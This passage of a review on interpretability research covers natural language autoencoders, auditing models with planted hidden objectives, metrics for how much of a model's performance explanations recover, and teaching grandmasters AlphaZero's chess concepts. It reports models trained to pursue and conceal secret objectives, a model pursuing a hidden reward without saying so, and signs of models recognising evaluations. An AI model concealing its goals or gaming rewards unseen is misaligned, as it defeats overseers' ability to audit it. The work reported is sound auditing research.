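The reward does not require the sentences to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced increasingly garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these by reading snippets of text and listing the information a language model would need to predict the next words. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final figure. The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction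 became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

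The edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment is harder to explain that way. A user asked for an odd number, while the instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no number. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

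The best example of a discovery comes from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Nobody had chosen "the user is really Russian" as a concept to test for, and the discovery gave the developers an explanation they could act on.

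Earlier methods would have required researchers to choose a question first. An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about an activation, such as which language a text is in. The training uses activations from conversations where the answers are already known and serve as labels. NLAs build on this idea but replace the questions and answers with reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their own activation oracles and found them hard to rely on, because rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent and the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers.

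NLA descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the theme of a text were more often right than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

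Claims about what a model privately represents are much harder to check than claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself. Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognised an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and on less than 1 percent of real conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data. The measure fell or stayed the same when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, which supports its validity. However, nobody knows the true rate, and on one test the measure missed suspicions that the model had stated plainly in writing. Since the verbaliser is a capable language model, it could also infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred.

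### Models with a planted secret

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know what it is and can check whether an interpretability method finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a Claude model a secret objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing the reason.

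Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Researchers later gave the same task to an AI agent. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. The SAE may have served mainly as a complicated way of searching the documents.

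NLAs did better at this test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one on generic text, without any of the documents about the study, and gave it to an auditing agent that had no access to the training data. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew of documented flaws in reward models and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that the agent won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 percent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on generic text did not help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's output described this as a known reward model bias.

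The NLA improved the agent's results modestly, but the agent still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The NLA also had an advantage that an outside tool would lack. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the secret, so the invented study was already in its weights, and training may partly have taught the verbaliser to state what was in those weights. However, an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but did not connect them to reward models, which suggests that the successful NLA relied on information in the activations. When the agent could search the documents from the model's early training, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

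Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used simpler secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One group of models was trained to hint at a word without ever using it. Another group tailored their answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it. Methods that read activations, including SAEs, helped an auditor guess the secrets. The most effective technique overall was *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling requires no access to activations, so it is a black-box baseline that an interpretability method ought to beat.

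Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared many tools on 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a particular country. Half of the models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. Additional training taught them not to confess. An investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually received one further tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool:

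| Tool | Looks inside the model | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | no | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | no | 58.0 |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | no | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | no | 51.6 |
| Steering activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3 |

The helper model wrote many different prompts at once. Without it, the three black-box techniques did no better than chat, so much of their success came from trying more prompts. Steering towards honesty made the results worse, and SAEs made little difference on any kind of model.

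Interpretability tools did help on one group of models, those that had learned from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. Success on these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, averaged over five such tools. But continuing raw text with the helper model reached 86.6 percent on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could surface good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes neglected the tool or failed to turn that evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger agent might therefore get more out of the interpretability tools. The benchmark predates NLAs, so it does not show how they would compare with the helper model.

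Neurons may also be useful in such audits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a model before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. They also tested methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge of cybersecurity, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The comparison needs a copy of the model from before the change, which developers usually have. For a concept that a network learned during its original training, no such copy exists, except perhaps an earlier stage of the same run, in which everything else differs too.

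### Why an unknown concept is harder to find

Researchers write a planted secret down before they train it into the model, and the auditor only has to produce a sentence that matches. AuditBench's results suggest that such descriptions matter, since the tools with a helper model helped most on models trained on descriptions of their behavior. They helped much less on models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. No text describes a concept that is new to people, so a network can only have learned it from examples.

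An NLA would have particular trouble with such a concept, because it can only report in words that the reconstructor can interpret. If no short phrase names the concept, the NLA might describe it loosely using familiar concepts, or leave it in the 20 to 40 percent of the variance that its descriptions don't explain. An SAE could give the concept a feature, since its dictionary doesn't consist of words, but someone would still have to work out what the passages that activate the feature have in common. Programmers could do that in a few tries if the feature responded to errors in code.

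Planting a secret also makes it prominent. The model with the hidden objective acted on its biases in many kinds of answers, and the auditor knew there was a single cause to look for. By contrast, a model might use an unknown concept in one prediction out of a million, and an auditor of a protein network would not know whether there was anything to find.

Planted secrets are in one respect harder to find than unlabelled concepts, because researchers train the models to conceal them. But the black-box tools that did best in AuditBench all need a model that writes text, so they wouldn't work on a protein network. An interpretability method for such a network has to reveal more than a biologist could learn by changing the sequence one amino acid at a time and watching how the prediction changes.

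## How much of a model's performance the recovered parts explain

A network's readable features may have little to do with why it performs so well. Researchers can test this by keeping only the parts they can explain and measuring how well those parts perform by themselves.

In the 1990s, computer scientists tried to turn trained networks into rules that people could read. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik approximated a network with a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to an answer. They judged the tree partly by its *fidelity*, the share of test cases where it gave the same answer as the network.

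High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the tree contains what made the network better than earlier methods. Suppose a network diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and an older method 80 percent, and that rules extracted from the network agree with it on 92 percent of patients. If the network is right in every case where they disagree, the rules are right only 82 percent of the time. They have kept 2 of the 10 points that the network gained. In general, the share of a gain that survives is

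share = (recovered parts − baseline) / (full model − baseline),

where each term is a performance score and the baseline is the older method. With a weak enough baseline, almost any explanation gets a high share.

### A network explained almost completely

The small network that adds numbers with a Fourier transform passes this test better than any large model has. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. It saw 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it works in four steps:

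1. It turns a and b into angles by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 360° × k/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines the two angles with the identities

 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

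The same method works for adding 9 and 5 on a clock with 12 hours. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 becomes 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could make one of them score highest. With k = 5, each hour is 150°. The answer 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbors and 1 for the best wrong answers, 4 and 12.

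To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed each of the five frequencies from the network's output scores, and each removal made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the recovered algorithm performed slightly better than the full network. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, which raised the loss by 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged. The loss was already tiny (0.00000024), so these percentages make no practical difference, but they show that the explanation left out nothing that the network's performance depended on.

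The training history shows that a capability gain may not reflect something a network has just learned. For thousands of passes through the training data, the network answered the training pairs correctly and most other pairs wrongly. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to almost 100 percent. But Nanda and colleagues found that the performance of the five frequencies alone had begun to improve long before this jump, and that the algorithm was in place by about pass 9,400. During the jump, the network was mainly discarding memorised answers. Someone who compared the network shortly before and after the jump would have found the algorithm in both versions.

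The analysis took a lot of manual work, and its result does not necessarily hold for other networks that do the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that some of these networks learn a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", and some run several algorithms in parallel. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

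### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Removing parts and measuring the loss shows how well an explanation does on average. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test, which measures how much someone could prove about a network using the explanation. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

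The attention that the network gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and the network then copies the number that gets the most attention. Given 39, 39, 39 and 40, it gives the 40 about 53 percent of its attention. If the other three numbers are 30, the 40 gets practically all of it.

A proof here is a calculation on the weights whose result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The most obvious one runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it would be hopeless for a language model. An explanation lets researchers skip most of the inputs, provided that they assume the worst about everything it doesn't cover. A good explanation therefore gives a short calculation and a high guaranteed accuracy:

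| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Run only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also treat all numbers well below the largest alike | about 2 million | 70.2 |

The second proof relies on how these networks combine what they attend to, which ensures that a network that is right on the simpler inputs made from the same numbers is also right on the full input. The third uses the finding about attention. The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, so the drop to 70 percent reflects what the researchers had to assume. Among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it can score a mechanistic explanation from any source and rewards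 both accuracy and simplicity.

The method handles small errors poorly when they have no pattern. Each part of a network deviates slightly from its explanation. In practice, these deviations mostly cancel out, but someone who can't explain why must assume they add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the assumed error grew to many times the real one and the guarantee became useless. This happened in single-layer networks, and they expect the problem to affect deeper ones. They suggest researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case. They also acknowledge that their proofs brought no qualitatively new insights.

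### Why 98 percent can be a poor result

For large language models, researchers use a looser measure. They replace the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, let the model continue from there, and record the loss. The usual score is

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ its loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero.

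Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. They mention this figure only in a footnote, because the baseline is a model with those activations set to zero, which performs so badly that even a very poor explanation scores well. They prefer to measure how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. For GPT-4 running on the reconstructions, this was about 10 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4 itself.

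Both results can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12 when its activations are set to zero and to 2.18 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. The reconstruction then recovers 9.82 of the 10 points of loss, or 98.2 percent. If the previous model had a loss of 2.2, however, the reconstruction keeps 0.02 of the new model's 0.2 improvement, or 10 percent. Most of the 98.2 percent comes from abilities that any decent language model has, such as spelling words correctly and finishing common phrases.

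GPT-4's last gains in capability may therefore lie in the part that the autoencoder did not recover. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because two models with the same loss can have different skills. The reconstructed GPT-4 might do slightly worse on every token and still keep most of its rarer abilities. Some of the extra loss may also arise because the later layers never trained on slightly distorted activations. A more direct test would be to run the reconstructed model on problems that the older model can't solve.

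In other ways, the 10 percent figure overstates how much has been recovered. It comes from replacing one layer, and errors would probably accumulate if researchers replaced them all. It also counts every feature as recovered, even those nobody can interpret. Gao and colleagues report that many features are not yet clean, especially in GPT-4, and that automatic descriptions can be far too broad. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still got a high score.

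They therefore tried a harder version on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model. They described each feature by the short token patterns that activate it, used those descriptions to predict the features' activations, and ran the model on the predictions. This did better than explaining only pairs of neighboring tokens, which is a low bar, and richer descriptions than these simple patterns might do better still. But the experiment comes closer than loss recovered to measuring what people have understood, because the model ran on predictions made from the descriptions.

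Figures from 2026 look better, although they measure different things. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders capture 60 to 80 percent of the variance in an activation, but variance, like loss recovered, is a poor measure of rare abilities. Tigges and colleagues measured only a 2.9 percent rise in loss after switching off most neurons, but for the OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76 that would be a rise of 0.022, about a year's improvement at the pace of 2022 to early 2026. Their result also shows only how few neurons someone would have to explain, without explaining them. The same applies to *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how well a small part of a model's computation can approximate its full output on a given input.

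### What the dictionaries leave out

If an autoencoder's errors came only from concepts it had not yet learned, a larger dictionary would eventually fix them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors of several hundred autoencoders trained on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each activation h, they tried to use a linear formula to predict from h the error h − ĥ, the part that the reconstruction ĥ misses.

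The formula explained a surprising amount of the variance in the error, between 15 and 72 percent depending on the autoencoder, so the autoencoders consistently miss whole groups of directions. The predictable part of the error shrank as the autoencoders grew, as it should if it contains concepts that a larger autoencoder can add. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

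The nonlinear part of the error, which a linear formula could not predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. Engels and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its features were about 5 points less interpretable. A better way of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

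When the researchers added either part of this residue back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the model uses what the autoencoder can't express. It remains unclear what the residue contains. It may consist of structure that doesn't fit the format of a dictionary, in which each concept is a single direction that is usually inactive, or it may be partly a by-product of the autoencoder's mistakes. The claim that it will persist in much larger dictionaries is an extrapolation, and in some other layers the nonlinear part did shrink somewhat. Still, a scientist searching a dictionary for an unknown concept can't assume that the missing concepts are just rarer versions of the ones already there.

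### Explaining one answer at a time

Anthropic's work on the Dallas question has the smaller goal of explaining how a model arrives at one particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method. Researchers build a *replacement model*, in which readable features replace the neurons, and then draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features.

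According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the largest replacement model agrees with the original about the most likely next token on only 50 percent of prompts. Craven and Shavlik call this kind of agreement fidelity. To study a particular prompt, researchers add *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference between the two models. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

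Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experiment supported one of these successes. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". But the same graph also contained a shortcut that led to "Austin" without the intermediate step. In poems, they found features for a planned rhyme about half of the time. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the features had failed to capture the plan.

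The quarter is a subjective estimate based on prompts that Lindsey and colleagues chose, but it is one of the more useful figures in this field because it includes the failures. If failures are more common on the kinds of problems that only the newest models can solve, researchers can explain less than a quarter of a capability gain.

### Whether stronger models are easier to read

Chris Olah conjectured that models are hard to interpret when they are too weak to form clear concepts, become easier to interpret as they improve, and then become harder again as their concepts become foreign to people. Synthesis AI's blog post *AI Safety III* calls the first hard stage the "valley of confused abstractions". *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports that his evidence for the improvement was that the image network InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He had no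 evidence for the final decline because no models with such foreign concepts existed. Hubinger thinks the decline may reflect the limits of unaided human readers, so models might keep getting easier to interpret for people with help from AI systems.

Synthesis AI criticizes the curve for putting all capabilities on a single scale. A model can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so its concepts might be in the valley for some subjects and beyond human understanding in others.

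In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used human participants to test the relationship. They compared six image models, two trained on labelled images and four *foundation models*, which are trained on broader data for general use. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and used 559 images to select the features that mattered most for recognising what the images showed. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, with the relevant areas highlighted, and an artificial image generated to activate it. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active or described the feature in their own words.

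Earlier studies asked participants to choose which of two images activated a feature. Colin and colleagues found that people could often choose correctly by elimination. When the example images carried almost no information, participants still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for one network and 54 percent for another. After they corrected for this, the network that had seemed less interpretable ranked as the more interpretable one.

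The new study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. A random click would score about 50 on the first task. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Training | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
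| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower on both measures than ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labelled images. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is poor evidence that they do.

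Colin and colleagues compared six models, too few to support their conclusion that capability and readability are unrelated. None of the correlations they found was statistically significant, but with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Most of those for classifying images and outlining objects were between −0.5 and −0.8, which is compatible with no relationship but also with a fairly strong tendency for better models to be harder to read. The data do rule out a simple rule in either direction. ViT-B was easier to read than the smaller ViT-S, and DINOv3 was easier to read than its predecessor DINOv2.

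Two other properties predicted readability better. Features were easier to understand if they responded to a small area of the image (a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score), and if the model grouped objects into broad categories the way people do (0.84). Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people, which would fit the last part of Olah's curve. Another, simpler explanation is that a feature that responds to most of a photograph is hard to identify even if it represents a familiar concept. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages features that respond to small areas, which may be why it did better than DINOv2.

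The study measures how clear individual features are, but the effort of explaining a whole model also depends on how many features it has. That number seems to grow with capability. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token also rose about twentyfold with model size. Olah accepted in 2019 that a faithful translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines.

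Most of that code would describe things that earlier models could already do. To learn what a new model has added, researchers would need a way to find the new code. Olah's team was already working on one, called *model diffing*, which compares two models concept by concept. It still depends on how completely researchers can read both models. If the readable parts of the new model perform no better than the old model, comparing those parts may miss what improved.

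## Teaching chess experts concepts taken from AlphaZero

Researchers can compare a network with the best human experts instead of with an older model. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Few experiments come closer to testing the whole argument, from superhuman performance to knowledge that people can use.

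### What only the machine knows

Schut and colleagues write H for human knowledge of chess and M for the machine's. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains familiar concepts such as king safety, which McGrath and colleagues had already found in AlphaZero with probes. Schut and colleagues looked for M − H, the knowledge that only the machine has. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the same work, calls this "hidden knowledge".

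Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose that move. The move turned out to be very strong.

A program can also play better than people without having any concept they lack. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't possess. They count the last two as superhuman knowledge. Computing power could account for much of the advantage, since much of the strength of these programs comes from search, and no grandmaster can learn to examine thousands of positions per move.

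To check that M − H (concepts found in AlphaZero but not in human play) wasn't empty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, which has 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The board positions covered about the same number of directions in both sets (728 and 730), so the difference arose inside the network. But a direction isn't necessarily a concept, and games between players who moved at random might also cover more directions than grandmaster games. The result is therefore weak evidence that the layer held anything to learn, though it gave the researchers a reason to search it.

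### Separating good plans from inferior ones

In place of labels, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search:

1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever makes the stronger version choose differently is probably something it learned late in training.
2. They ran the search on each position and recorded the line of play it preferred, along with lines it had examined and rated lower.
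3. They recorded the network's activations at every position along these lines.
4. They looked for a direction v in the activations that separates the preferred line from the inferior ones.

If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of an inferior one, the problem is to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T,

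where T is the length of the line. The sum of absolute values favors a direction that uses few activations, on the view that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. Each further inferior line adds its own inequalities, which rules out more of the directions that fit by accident. For plans that aim to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is *convex*, which means that a computer can reliably find the best solution.

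An all-zero v would satisfy every inequality as written, so a working version has to require some minimum gap. Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has two activations. After one move, they are (2, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 1) on the inferior one. After two moves, they are (3, 1) and (1, 2). The differences are (1, 0) and (2, −1), and the sparsest solution is v = (1, 0). It gives zero weight to the second activation because the first is enough to distinguish the lines.

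A direction found from one position may apply only to that position, so the researchers searched for other positions where the same v separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. They called these positions *prototypes* of the concept and used them for all later teaching.

### Two filters

To remove useless candidate directions, Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn from the prototypes. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that could play chess but agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

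For the concepts that passed, training the student for about 50 epochs on a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the prototypes. This comparison tests whether v could be just the network's general estimate of who is winning, which would also tend to be higher along a good line. If it were, the prototypes would be ordinary good moves, and training on them would have no particular advantage over training on random positions.

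But students that had trained on prototypes also did better than the others on random positions, so some of the benefit was not specific to the concept. The prototypes may have been better training material in general, perhaps because they came from difficult positions.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from the k main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the k main directions in human games:

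novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

This measure is sensible, but it only compares games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in grandmaster games, for example because opponents avoid it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any complex idea will be related to known ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage, and that judging novelty is partly subjective.

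### Four grandmasters

The participants were grandmasters who all held or had held world championship titles. In the first of three phases, each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. The grandmasters were not told which concept a puzzle belonged to, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

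| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together, they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the teaching and 47 percent after. (The article gives the last gain as 6 points, apparently without adjusting for the missing puzzle.) Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

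Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten concepts that changed would show a rise between 5 and 6 percent of the time. So the improvement is probably real, but less certain than the published standard error suggests.

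The cause of the improvement is much less clear, because the study had no control group of grandmasters. The experiment with student networks used random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Someone who has just seen a dozen puzzles in which the natural move is wrong will probably look for an unnatural move in the next one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level search for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster solved none of the first 12 puzzles and 5 of the next 12, and getting used to the task could explain part of that improvement. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and with only four per concept in each phase, one easy puzzle changes a score by 25 percentage points. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and call for a larger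 study.

Outsiders would have trouble repeating the study exactly because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. But the prototypes used in the teaching are public, so someone could use them to teach other strong players and add a control group.

### Learning without a stated rule

Nobody could tell the grandmasters what the concepts were. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour weakens the position of Black's king because the pawn has advanced. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together, and still come out ahead. If Black's pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

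In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare the advance of a pawn in front of its own king. Both plans improve White's pieces and exploit a weakness in a way that players would usually avoid. Schut and colleagues admit that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what else the two have in common. They also graphed how the concept relates to known ones and found links to *space* (how much of the board a player controls) and to recapturing pieces, but these links don't define the concept.

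The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four after it. The players' comments suggest that they understood individual plans. One explained in detail which threats the quiet queen move stops and how the pawn advance would follow, and called the advance "not natural". Others called ideas "clever" or "something new", but also "very complicated", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. The published comments contain no rule that another player could use to decide when to apply the concept.

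There may even be no such rule. In the first puzzle, the outcome depends on one pawn, and AlphaZero's search can verify this by calculation. A player who has learned to consider the bishop's detour still has to calculate whether the sacrifice works.

Orgad and colleagues rank the study among the best examples of interpretability with a concrete, tested use. It had a result outside interpretability research, since people at the top of their field scored better. But the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, which are AlphaZero's outputs, and the network's internals determined which positions they saw. Measuring what this selection contributed would require a control group that studied positions chosen without using the internals, such as a random sample of those where AlphaZero's two versions disagreed. If that group improved just as much, the concept directions would have added nothing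 to the teaching.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a way to supply the missing explanation. They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, which would find out what a player already understands, introduce an invented word for a new concept, set puzzles at the right level and answer questions. They did not test this idea in an experiment. Such a teacher's words would also need to correspond reliably to the concept in the network, or it might give a persuasive explanation of something else.

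### What Go players learned from moves alone

Go professionals have been learning from superhuman programs since 2017 without looking inside them. The programs show the move they would play and each player's chance of winning. A player can try another move and see how the estimate changes. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes such programs as ubiquitous in serious study.

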